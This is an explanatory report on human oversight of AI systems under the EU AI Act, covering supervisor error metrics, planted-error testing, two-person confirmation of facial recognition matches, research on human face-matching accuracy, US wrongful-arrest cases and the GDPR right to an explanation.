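A small deployer may have too few cases to see a pattern. If a town's software flags 30 people a year, three extra flags on non-citizens could easily be due to chance. The provider can combine data from 200 such towns, which is one reason Article 72 gives it its own duty of post-market monitoring. The provider must actively and systematically collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and check that the system still meets the Act's requirements. The data may come from deployers or other sources.

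Article 72 also requires a monitoring plan. The Act originally instructed the Commission to set a binding template, but the amending law replaced this with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The European Parliament and Council wanted providers to have more freedom to design monitoring that suits their organisation. As a result, two providers of similar recruitment tools may collect figures that aren't comparable.

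The last of these duties is to report serious incidents under Article 73. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report the incident as soon as it establishes that the system caused it or probably did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, the report is due within 15 days of the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becoming aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for disrupted infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The provider must then investigate and take corrective action. Before informing the authority, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. If the incident concerns fundamental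 rights, the market surveillance authority notifies the public bodies that protect those rights.

These time limits suit a crash or a power cut better than discrimination in a benefits system. Such discrimination has no obvious date, and a provider becomes aware of it only when somebody adds up the figures. A provider that monitors carefully will therefore have more to report than one that does not. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on incident reports by 2 August 2025, and the Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) presented a draft that September.

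Article 73 applies from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu. The amending law did not change that date, because it postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections contain Articles 12 and 26 and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Articles 72 and 73 apply only to providers of high-risk systems, so they can have little practical effect before 2 December 2027.

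### Override rate, detection rate and false-override rate

Logs can also show how well supervisors perform. Three measures are useful for this:

- The **override rate** is the share of all reviewed outputs that supervisors change.
- The **detection rate**, *d*, is the share of wrong outputs that they catch and correct.
- The **false-override rate**, *f*, is the share of right outputs that they reverse.

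For yes-or-no decisions, these measures determine whether review reduces errors. If the system is wrong in a share *p* of cases, supervisors miss *p*(1 − *d*) of all cases and add (1 − *p*)*f* new errors. The error rate after review is therefore:

*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*

Without review, the error rate would be *p*. Review lowers it only if *pd*, the share of all decisions in which supervisors correct an error, is greater than (1 − *p*)*f*, the share in which they add one. The override rate is the sum of these quantities, *pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*, so it can't be used to tell whether review helps, which depends on the difference between them.

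If a system makes 10,000 decisions, 500 of them wrong, and supervisors override 300, the override rate is 3% whether or not the overridden decisions were wrong.

| | 200 overrides are right | 50 overrides are right |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate *d* | 200 of 500 (40%) | 50 of 500 (10%) |
| False-override rate *f* | 100 of 9,500 (1.1%) | 250 of 9,500 (2.6%) |
| Errors that supervisors missed | 300 | 450 |
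| Errors that supervisors added | 100 | 250 |
| **Errors after review** | **400** | **700** |

Review reduces errors only if more than half of the 300 overrides are right. If 200 are right, it removes a net 100 errors. If only 50 are right, the organisation makes 200 more errors than it would have without supervisors.

The override rate sets an upper limit on how many errors supervisors can have caught, though it doesn't measure whether review helps. Polish counsellors changed 0.58% of the profiles that their software produced in the first half-year. If 5% of the profiles were wrong, these changes corrected at most 12% of the errors.

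More accurate software leaves less room for mistaken overrides. With *d* at 40% and *p* at 5%, review helps as long as *f* stays below about 2.1%. If the provider improves the software so that *p* falls to 1%, the limit drops to about 0.4%:

- At *p* = 5%, *f* must be below (0.05 × 0.40) ÷ 0.95 = 2.1%.
- At *p* = 1%, *f* must be below (0.01 × 0.40) ÷ 0.99 = 0.4%.

The supervisors who got 200 of their 300 overrides right had a false-override rate of 1.1%. If they keep working in the same way after the update, they will correct 40 of the 100 remaining errors and add about 104 new ones. The organisation will end up with about 164 errors, compared with 100 if the supervisors had not intervened. Their detection rate may also fall, since the EDPS notes that people become less vigilant when errors are rare. An organisation should therefore measure its supervisors' performance again after every major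 update.

The formula counts all errors equally, which may not be appropriate. Of 150 overrides at a benefits office, 50 might restore payments to honest claimants and 100 might restore them to fraudsters. This adds 50 errors overall. But if the office considers a wrongful suspension three times as harmful as a wrongful payment, the overrides prevent more harm than they cause. Management should choose the weighting openly and in advance, because someone who picks it afterwards can make almost any review look worthwhile.

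An average can also hide unequal protection. If supervisors catch 190 of 400 wrong outputs about citizens and 10 of 100 about non-citizens, their detection rate is 40% overall but only 10% for non-citizens. To see such differences, the office has to calculate *d* and *f* separately for each group.

### Planted errors, samples and decisions without the system

An organisation can calculate the override rate from its logs. To calculate the other two rates, it also needs to know which outputs were wrong, and the software cannot identify those itself. The EDPS checklist contains three methods that can help.

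**Planted errors** measure how often supervisors catch mistakes. The Dutch authority's draft guidance also suggests using them. Airports use Threat Image Projection, which adds pictures of weapons and other threats to X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable intervals. The software then tells the screener whether they spotted the threat, so the test also serves as training. A benefits office could use invented claimants, so that nobody loses money if a supervisor misses the error. The EDPS recommends recording how accurately and how quickly supervisors respond.

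Planting only a few errors gives a rough estimate of how often supervisors catch mistakes. If they catch 16 out of 20, their measured detection rate is 80%, but the true rate could be between about 58% and 92% (a 95% confidence interval). If they catch 160 out of 200, the range narrows to about 74% to 85%. Neither result measures how often the software is wrong in real cases or how often supervisors reverse correct outputs.

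The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. A supervisor who notices a birth year of 1896 may still overlook a yearly income that the software has read as a monthly one. Errors from past complaints make a better test than invented ones, although they leave out anything that nobody has complained about. To test for discrimination, an office could plant pairs of files that differ only in the claimant's name and give the two files in each pair to different supervisors. If supervisors confirm the flag more often when the name sounds foreign, the human review itself is discriminatory.

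**Sampling** means having a second person decide a selection of past cases again, without seeing the first supervisor's answer. The EDPS checklist suggests 10% of the logs as an example and says the sample should include different outcomes, such as approvals as well as refusals. A random sample can provide estimates of *p*, *d* and *f* for real cases. But the accuracy of these estimates depends on the second person's decisions, and two colleagues with the same training may make the same mistakes.

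A 10% sample of the 10,000 decisions would contain about 50 wrong outputs. If the supervisors had caught 20 of them, the true detection rate would probably lie between 28% and 54%. If the software improved so that only 1% of outputs were wrong, a sample of the same size would contain about ten. Catching four of those would be compatible with a detection rate between 17% and 69%. As the software improves, sampling therefore gives a less precise estimate of the detection rate, while mistaken overrides do more damage.

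The organisation can find out whether review reduces errors at all with less work, by rechecking only the 300 overrides and not the other 9,700 decisions. Review reduces errors only if more than half of the overrides are right. Rechecking them won't show how many errors the supervisors missed, so it doesn't replace a random sample.

The EDPS points out that sampling examines decisions only after they have taken effect, which is too late for the people concerned. People whose cases are not sampled benefit only if the organisation uses the findings to correct other cases. The EDPS recommends representative samples and closer scrutiny where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low. A sample must also include people whom the software did not flag. Otherwise reviewers would have the same blind spot as the Dutch officials, who saw only the applications that the model had picked out.

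**Decisions without the system** show how much the software influences supervisors. An office could randomly select some closed cases and ask supervisors to decide them without seeing the software's output. If supervisors agree with the software in 95% of cases when they see its output and 80% when they do not, the output probably changes their answer in about 15% of cases. This difference does not show whether the output makes decisions better or worse, since the software may detect things that people overlook.

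Such a comparison would help to interpret a figure from Spain, where the police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit that the EDPS describes found that officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. If officers would have reached the same conclusion alone in only 70% of those cases, the software determined the outcome in the other 30%. The comparison can also reveal whether supervisors are losing the skill to judge a case alone, which they would need if the software had to be switched off.

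The EDPS checklist proposes reporting detection and override rates to management. This is sensible as long as management does not make the override rate a target. Supervisors who must change 3% of outputs can do so by picking files at random, and the figures would look the same as if they had read the files.

### How to test compliance with Article 14

Article 14 sets no minimum detection rate for effective oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor could test whether oversight is effective. One is a checklist of whether the supervisor has had suitable training, knows about the tendency to trust the software too much and has access to a stop button. The other is an empirical test, in which supervisors use the system for a set period while researchers record whether they notice wrong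 outputs, override the ones they should and intervene when necessary. Researchers could also compare designs, such as different ways of explaining the same output.

Checklists take little effort, but an organisation can complete every item and still have supervisors who catch almost no errors. Empirical tests measure how well supervisors catch errors, but they require expertise in psychology or human-computer interaction, and the results may not carry over from one workplace to another. Langer and colleagues add that nobody has settled how often to repeat a test, for instance after an update or a change of staff. Some requirements are also hard to test. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system cannot satisfy at the same time, so people may disagree about which outputs a supervisor should have overridden.

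They suggest combining the two methods, for example by adding an empirical test when a checklist does not give a clear enough result. That would save money, but it could miss the worst cases. A company with a stop button and a certificate for every training course would get a very clear result, even if its supervisors had a detection rate of 10%. It would be safer to choose which systems need an empirical test based on the harm they could cause, and to use the checklist to find out why supervisors did badly.

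The break-even condition could serve as a minimum, because oversight that adds more harm than it removes can hardly "prevent or minimise" risks, as Article 14(2) requires. This minimum is easy to meet, since a supervisor who catches one error in 100 and never reverses a correct output would pass. But checking even this requires measurements, which a checklist does not provide.

A provider can recruit typical users for a trial, but the results no longer apply if a deployer later gives its supervisors three minutes per file instead of 12. The deployer would have to repeat the test under its own working conditions, which Article 26 does not expressly require.

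### The draft standards on human oversight

Langer and colleagues warn that, without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, because an organisation can always argue afterwards that it did its best. The European standard meant to fill this gap, prEN 18229-3, is still a draft. It belongs to the same framework as the draft on logging. The German standards institute, DIN, published the English text as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) on 7 August and accepted comments until 7 October.

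The draft's table of contents lists three kinds of oversight measure: retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. It also has headings on how quickly a human must react, what to do when real-time intervention is technically impossible, and how to deal with overload. According to DIN, one section covers awareness of automation bias and another covers testing for it. The section on testing is promising because Article 14(4) requires only awareness.

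According to BSI's web page *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It will therefore probably affect the software and its instructions more than the staffing of a benefits office, although one part covers measures that deployers carry out.

Its final stages may be quick. European standards normally go through a round of comments, called the enquiry, and then a formal vote. To speed up standards for the AI Act, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an exceptional measure that lets a standard skip the vote if the enquiry's outcome is positive. Comments from the enquiry would then go into the next version. If they apply this measure to the oversight standard, a weakness pointed out by October 2026 could remain in the first published version, which providers may be using when the high-risk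 duties begin in December 2027. Providers who follow the standard will be presumed compliant only once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

An international standard, ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), is also in preparation. It was a committee draft when Langer and colleagues wrote about it in 2025, and had become a draft international standard by November that year. DIN's listing gives 16 February 2026 as the end of the public enquiry. A company anywhere could use the guidance to design its oversight, but following it would not by itself create a presumption that the company complies with the AI Act.

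## Authentication of matches, reviewers and reviews

Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor's face to a photo on a list of banned fans, and two guards are logged as having confirmed the match. Authenticating this entry means establishing whether the visitor is the banned fan, whether those two guards were the people who checked, and whether anyone checked at all. Each question needs its own evidence, because two careful guards can both be wrong, and a correct match may have gone through without anyone looking at it.

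In computing, authentication usually has the narrower meaning of proving that users are who they claim to be, for example when a phone compares its owner's face with a stored one. The AI Act calls this kind of comparison biometric verification and does not class it as high-risk. Remote biometric identification compares a face with a whole database, usually without the person taking part. A large database contains many people who look alike, so a wrong match is more likely.

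### Two people for one match

Article 14(5) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, bars deployers of remote biometric identification systems from acting on an identification unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. A manager who signs without comparing the faces would not count, because the article requires verification as well as confirmation. "Separately" suggests that each person makes their own comparison, but the Act does not specify whether the second may know the first person's answer. Under recital 73, one of the two can be the person who operates the system.

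The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. A police force therefore cannot exempt itself. The only justification for the exception in the recital is the "specificities" of these areas.

The best practical argument for the exception is speed. An officer watching a live camera may have seconds before a wanted person leaves the station, and a small border post may have only one officer on duty at night. Volume is a weaker argument, because only matches need a second look. *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant*, published in Eurasia Review, describes a 2026 trial in which police in Western Australia scanned more than 905,000 faces and received 209 alerts. At five minutes per alert, a second reviewer would have needed about 17 hours to check them all.

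Eight of those alerts were wrong. The police reported this as 0.0009% of the faces scanned, but it is 3.8% of the alerts, which is the more relevant figure for someone stopped because of an alert.

The main argument against the exception is that it removes the second check where a mistake can do the most harm. A misidentification that makes a football fan miss a match may send a suspect to jail. A national law could take account of both arguments by waiving the second check only for urgent live alerts and requiring it before police apply for a warrant.

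### Searches of recorded images

Police often run a search days or weeks after a crime, using an image from a security camera. Article 26(10), on the European Commission's page about deployers, covers these searches when police are looking for a particular person suspected or convicted of an offence. Police must request authorisation, in advance or within 48 hours, from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions are binding and open to judicial review. If the request is rejected, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

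Police do not need authorisation to identify a potential suspect for the first time on the basis of objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. This exemption is a large gap, because identifying an unknown person is one of the main reasons to search recorded images.

Even for a first identification, Article 26(10) prohibits police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output. Police must also document each use in the police file and report on their use every year. But "solely" raises the same difficulty as in Article 22 of the GDPR. An officer who glances at two photos and finds them similar could argue that the arrest no longer rests on the output alone. The value of that check depends on how well people can compare strangers' faces.

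### How well people match faces

People who review face recognition matches are worse at it than most employers would expect. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports a test of Australian Passport Office staff on a task modelled on their own work. The office's software searches existing passports for an applicant's face, in case the applicant already has a passport under another name, and displays the eight most similar faces. Staff then decide which face, if any, is the applicant's. In the experiment, half of the lists contained an older photo of the applicant, and participants had 18 seconds for each list.

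| Group | People tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists among other tasks | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

The passport officers had served for between two months and 26 years, but length of service made no difference to their individual scores, which ranged from 20% to 85%. An employer therefore cannot infer from seniority that someone has the "necessary competence" to confirm a match. White and colleagues propose using a test to select staff.

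The examiners did better mainly because they chose the wrong person less often, which is the error that can lead to a wrongful arrest. But the experiment included only seven examiners and could not separate the effect of training from that of talent. *Error Rates* also suggests that the task will get harder as databases grow, because software that searches millions of photos finds closer look-alikes than a human assembling a line-up could.

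Comparing just two faces is easier, but *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports error rates of up to 20% even with good, evenly lit photos. White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) report in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* that passport officers accepted 14% of fraudulent photos when comparing photos with people standing in front of them.

Reviewers who know the software's answer can also be less accurate than the software alone. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, asked 129 members of the public to judge pairs of faces. Participants then saw the answer of a simulated system, which was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9%, but it would have been 92.3% if they had accepted every answer the system gave.

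Seeing the system's answer made people less accurate on the pairs it got wrong. The share of correct answers fell by 31% when people had viewed the faces for ten seconds, and by about 45% when they had viewed them for two or five. The system made only six errors, too few to establish that time pressure worsens the effect. Participants also could not look at the faces again after seeing the answer, whereas real reviewers usually can.

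Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, found a similar weakness among 94 participants recruited at German universities. When a system described as 95% accurate gave wrong advice, participants' odds of answering correctly were about a seventh of what they were when its advice was right. Part of that gap may be due to the faces, since pairs that software misjudges may also be harder for people to judge. Hua and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing answers to the same pairs before and after the advice.

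Irrelevant information can also change how similar two faces seem. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025), 149 people compared a suspect's photo with those of three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the candidates had randomly assigned confidence scores. Participants rated the face with the highest score as the most similar, though they did not select it as the culprit more often. In another task, the candidates had randomly assigned biographical details. Of those who selected a culprit, 51% chose the candidate with convictions for similar crimes, about twice the share for either of the others. The participants had no training, but according to the paper, many real users have none either.

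### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose that each reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of false matches. If the second decides independently of the first, both accept 0.20 × 0.20 = 4%. If the second simply copies the first half the time, the share is:

0.20 × (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.20) = 12%

| Second reviewer | False matches accepted, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 200 |
| Decides independently | 40 |
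| Copies the first half the time | 120 |
| Always copies the first | 200 |

Even reviewers who never copy each other are unlikely to let through only 4% of false matches, because they tend to make mistakes on the same faces. Suppose that 250 of the 1,000 false matches are close look-alikes, which each reviewer accepts 65% of the time, and that each accepts only 5% of the other 750. Each reviewer still accepts 200 false matches. But both accept about 106 of the look-alikes and two of the others, so about 108 false matches get through, almost as many as when the second reviewer copies half the time.

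A deployer can do more to stop reviewers from copying earlier results than to stop look-alikes from misleading them. Stewart and Kukucka recommend that a qualified colleague verify each judgment without knowing what the first reviewer decided. They also suggest hiding the software's score until the reviewer has recorded a decision, and adding faces of people known to be innocent to the candidate list. If the second reviewer can see that a colleague has already confirmed the match, the deployer may comply with the wording of Article 14(5) but lose much of its benefit.

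A second reviewer also causes more true matches to be rejected. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 20% of true matches, one reviewer loses 200 out of 1,000 and two independent reviewers lose 360, because both must accept a match. This is a serious drawback for a police force looking for a dangerous person, and a better argument for the exception than staffing. A third person could settle disagreements. The force would then wrongly reject 10.4% of true matches, far fewer than with two independent reviewers, but would also wrongly accept 10.4% of false ones, more than twice as many. Article 14(5) seems to allow a third reviewer, because it requires two people to confirm a match but does not mention a third who disagrees.

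### Wrongful arrests after officers "confirmed" a match

The United States has the best-documented cases. Yu and Wessler's *More than a dozen wrongful arrests* (April 2026) lists 14 people whom US police wrongfully arrested because of false facial recognition results. Both authors work for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represents some of those people. By September the known total was at least 16, according to Clare Garvie of the Policing Project, cited in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother*. This total includes only cases that became public, and nobody knows how many searches US police run, so it cannot be used to calculate an error rate.

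Kimberlee Williams, who lived in Oklahoma, spent six months in jail over bank frauds in Maryland, a state she had never visited. A bank investigator had sent a camera image to a mailing list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that facial recognition had identified her. Police in two other counties learned only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case. Detectives compared the photos and thought they looked similar.

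These confirmations all came from one search by an unknown person, though on paper they could pass for several separate ones. Nobody checked whether Williams had been in Maryland. A rule that only sets a minimum number of reviewers would not have protected her.

Jason Killinger's arrest also involved two officers. In 2023 a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Killinger to a man it had banned for falling asleep on its property. Killinger had several identity documents in a different name from the banned man's, so the police officer phoned a sergeant for advice. According to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, the sergeant told the officer to arrest Killinger and identify him by his fingerprints. This phone call was not a second comparison of the faces, and the officer later testified that the arrest should never have happened without corroboration.

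A correct match can also lead police to an innocent person, because identifying the person in a photo does not establish who committed the crime. In Jacksonville, Florida, a sex offender used photos copied from another man's Facebook page to contact someone he believed was a 13-year-old girl. Police searched for the face in the photos and arrested the man it belonged to, as Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* reports. Expert examiners would have confirmed the match, since the photos did show him.

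Police in Fargo, North Dakota, also searched the wrong picture. A woman had used a fake identity card in a series of bank thefts, and police ran the photo on the card through facial recognition. The software suggested Angela Lipps of Tennessee, who was in custody from July to December 2025. Origo's *Hat hónapig volt börtönben egy nagymama egy MI-alapú arcfelismerő tévedése miatt* (2026) reports that officers wrongly believed the software had analysed the banks' camera footage. Fargo's police chief at the time later pointed out that a person whose photo is on a fake card did not necessarily use it. According to Lipps's lawsuit, police in neighbouring West Fargo saw the same match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it.

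Police often try to corroborate a match by showing a witness a set of photos that includes the person the software found. An identification made this way is weak evidence, because the software selected that person for resembling the culprit, and the others in the set may resemble the culprit less. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such a line-up.

Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in 2020, and he sued with the ACLU's help. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit officers may no longer request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition lead and a photo line-up. Indiana has put similar protection into state law. Detroit's rule is clearer than Article 26(10) about what counts as confirmation, because under it, a photo line-up, which is a common way to confirm a match, is not enough.

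*A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* proposes a test that would work under either rule, which is to remove the match and ask what reliable, independent evidence still connects the person to the crime. There was very little such evidence against Robert Dillon, whom police in Florida arrested in 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant. The software had reported 93% confidence, based on an officer's phone photos of a security screen. According to Reason's *ACLU Sues After Facial Recognition Falsely Identifies Florida Man* (2026), the restaurant's manager had described the culprit as a regular customer, but Dillon lived about 300 miles away. Police had also checked licence plate readers, which had not detected Dillon's vehicles in the town around that time.

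### Proving who reviewed a match

For remote biometric identification, the AI Act requires more detailed logs than for other high-risk systems. Under Article 12(3), in the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the system must at least be able to record:

- when each use started and ended;
- the database it searched;
- the input data that led to a match; and
- the identity of the people who verified the result under Article 14(5).

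A log of the input data could have exposed the mistake in Fargo, since anyone who opened it would have found the identity card photo instead of the banks' footage. The requirement to identify the verifiers refers to the two-person check, so if a national law waives that check for the police, it is unclear whether the log must still identify the one officer who reviewed the match. Article 26(10) requires the police file to document the use of the system, but does not expressly require a reviewer's name.

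A name in a log proves only that someone used that person's account. If two guards share a password, one of them can enter both confirmations. Personal logins with a second factor, such as a card or a code, make this harder, and so does software that rejects two confirmations from the same account. A digital signature adds evidence that someone used a particular key to sign the file and that nobody has altered the file since.

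Spain's AI authority, AESIA (2025), recommends in a non-binding guide that organisations protect their records against tampering and unauthorised access. Its example biometric log contains the two verifiers' identities, the result, the system's confidence and any software updates. The Act does not expressly require a record of how long each verifier looked or whether they disagreed at first.

### Proving that the review took place

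*Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (Phiri, 2026), a discussion on a European Commission forum, distinguishes a record that oversight occurred from evidence of what it consisted of. Phiri's example is a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital can probably prove that the override happened, but perhaps not what was on the screen or which version of the model was running. Royce Priem adds in a reply that some of these facts are impossible to reconstruct later, so the system has to save them at the time.

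Even a complete record has limits, which differ from one kind of evidence to another.

| Record | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| **Review time** | The reviewer had long enough to compare the faces | Whether the reviewer was looking at them |
| **Written reason** | The reviewer noticed a particular feature | Whether they noticed it before or after seeing the system's answer |
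| **Signature** | A particular person's account or key approved the file | Whether that person assessed it |
| **Decision saved before the score appears** | The reviewer formed a view without the score | Whether the view was careful or correct |

A review time that would be far too short for a benefits file can be normal for a face match. Without time pressure, people take about five or six seconds to judge a pair of faces, according to research that Hua and colleagues cite. An organisation that wants to use review times as evidence has to measure how long competent reviewers need for that task.

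A reviewer's reasons for confirming a face match are more useful if someone else can check them. A reviewer who has seen only the score could write "the faces match", but "same scar above the left eyebrow" names a detail that a colleague or a defence lawyer can look for in both photos. The reviewer may still have thought of the reason after deciding, so it is stronger evidence of independent judgement if the system saved it before displaying its own answer.

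A detective's signed statement was central to the arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio over a suspected fraudulent cheque in Florence, Kentucky. Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* reports that the detective stated in a criminal complaint that he had compared Osorio's police photo with the bank's video and that they matched. Judging by the images in the court file, Osorio and the man in the video had little in common beyond being Black and having facial hair. The complaint said only that the detective had found the photo with "investigative tools", so a judge reading it would not have learned that facial recognition was involved. Osorio was at work in Nebraska when the cheque was presented, and prosecutors dropped the case.

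The signature recorded who had vouched for the match, which helped Osorio sue that person, but it could not prove that the detective had compared the images with any care. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit proceed and ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests based only on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the detective is liable.

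Records help only if police make them, and Nathan Freed Wessler of the ACLU said that in some cases officers deliberately avoid noting that they used AI. Article 26(10) requires every use to be documented in the police file, so leaving one out breaks the law, but someone still has to discover the unrecorded search.

### The reviewers' own privacy

Logs that identify reviewers are also personal data about employees. A record of every decision, with its time and reason, lets an employer see who works slowly, who takes breaks and who disagrees with the software most often. This monitoring can discourage reviewers from disagreeing, as it may have done at the Polish job centres. An employer can reduce this effect by recording agreement and disagreement in the same detail and requiring a reason for both.

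The AI Act requires the system to be able to identify the people who verify a biometric match, but it does not require their names to be visible to every colleague or manager. An employer could show a code in the everyday log and keep the list of names separately, for use when someone complains, a court requests it or an investigation begins. AESIA's guide calls for confidentiality and for secure deletion after an appropriate period, which should protect reviewers as well as the people they check.

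An employer could collect more intrusive evidence by filming reviewers or tracking their eye movements to check whether they looked at both faces. But someone can look at two faces for ten seconds and still defer to the score, so constant surveillance would greatly reduce reviewers' privacy without proving that they had made their own assessment.

Planted test cases, which White and colleagues also suggest for face matching, reveal more about a reviewer's skill and require less data. They produce a personal accuracy score, which is itself sensitive. But when some passport staff get 20% of cases right and others 85%, the people whose faces they check have a strong interest in the employer knowing which staff are accurate. Using the scores to decide who reviews matches is easier to justify than using them to set pay.

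## Human review at the request of the person affected

In human review on request, a human re-examines a decision that has already been made, but only if the person affected asks. Other checks, such as a guard confirming a face match or staff reviewing a fraud flag, happen whether or not that person knows about them. To request a review, the person has to know about the decision, understand it well enough to see what may be wrong, and have the means to object. By then the decision has usually taken effect, for example by blocking an account or stopping a benefit.

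This kind of review has an advantage over earlier checks because the person affected often knows something that is not on file, for example that an unpaid bill belonged to the previous tenant.

Many people who are wrongly refused never reach a human reviewer. Suppose that a lender wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. If 80% of them learn that software played a part, half of those understand the reason well enough to spot the error, and 40% of those ask for a review, only 160 cases reach a human. A reviewer who corrects three quarters of them helps 120 people. Even a perfect reviewer would help only 160, so the lender could do more good by making its refusal letters clearer than by improving its reviewers.

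### Who has to act at each step

In EU law, the GDPR and the AI Act each cover some of the steps from receiving notice to going to court. The fines in the table are maximums, and for companies the higher of the two figures applies.

| Step | Legal basis | Who must act first | What a refusal can cost the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Notice** | AI Act, Article 26(11) | The deployer | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
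| **Explanation of a solely automated decision** | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The person | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| **Explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system** | AI Act, Article 86 | The person | Whatever penalty national law sets |
| **Human intervention and contest** | GDPR, Article 22(3) | The person | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| **Complaint** | GDPR, Article 77; AI Act, Article 85 | The person | An investigation, if the authority opens one |
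| **Court** | GDPR, Articles 79 and 82 | The person | Compensation, and often legal costs |

The person whose request the organisation refused receives none of the money from the fines. The refusal also means they have to wait longer and take another step.

### Notice

According to the European Commission's page about deployers, Article 26(11) requires an organisation to tell people when it uses a system listed in Annex III to make, or help make, decisions about them. This goes further than the GDPR, which requires organisations to disclose solely automated decisions but not every score that a human takes into account.

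The article does not specify when or how prominently the deployer must inform people. Recital 93 adds that the deployer should mention the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation, but recitals are not binding. A lender might therefore try to comply with one sentence deep in its terms and conditions. For police systems, a separate directive lets member states delay or limit the information to protect investigations.

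The EU postponed this duty, among others, to December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms. Until then, a job applicant may never learn that a recruiter read only the top 20 of a ranked list. Even after that date, a deployer that stays silent runs little risk of a complaint, because the people with most reason to complain don't know they have grounds to.

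### An explanation for a €10 phone contract

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in court papers as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy. The data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, relying on trade secrecy, and lost in October 2019.

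The agency still gave CK no further information. The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had already received enough, so she had to sue again. The information she had from the agency suggested that her credit standing was very good, which could hardly explain why the operator had turned her down. The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU) what Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR requires, and the CJEU answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

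The court held that people have a genuine right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them use their rights under Article 22(3), because nobody can properly contest a decision without knowing the reasons for it. The company must explain, in a way the person can understand, which personal data it used. It cannot refuse because the calculation is complicated, and providing only a mathematical formula or a description of every step is not enough.

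An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted the agency to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU suggested a simpler option, telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could write that it would have approved the loan if the applicant's income had been €300 a month higher.

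Such an answer is easy to understand and tells the applicant what to change, but it doesn't tell her whether the software also counted her age or her address against her. If the lender instead tells her that she would have got the loan at another address, she has a reason to object to the use of addresses. A company that is allowed to choose which difference to mention will probably choose the least embarrassing one. People can partly guard against this by asking for a copy of their data, which is a separate right under Article 15.

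The judgment also requires a company that invokes trade secrecy to give the information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a country cannot decide this in advance. SCHUFA had only told OQ that its factors were secret, whereas a company now has to justify its secrecy to someone who can see the information.

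CK had won in 2019, but the CJEU did not rule until 27 February 2025, and her case then went back to Vienna. Although the agency was legally responsible for explaining the assessment throughout those five years, CK had to pursue an explanation through one court after another. Few people would do that over a contract worth €120 a year.

### Explanations when a human took the decision

Article 15(1)(h) guarantees an explanation only of solely automated decisions. Article 86 of the AI Act partly fills this gap by covering decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if a human used their own judgement. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask for "clear and meaningful explanations"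 of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

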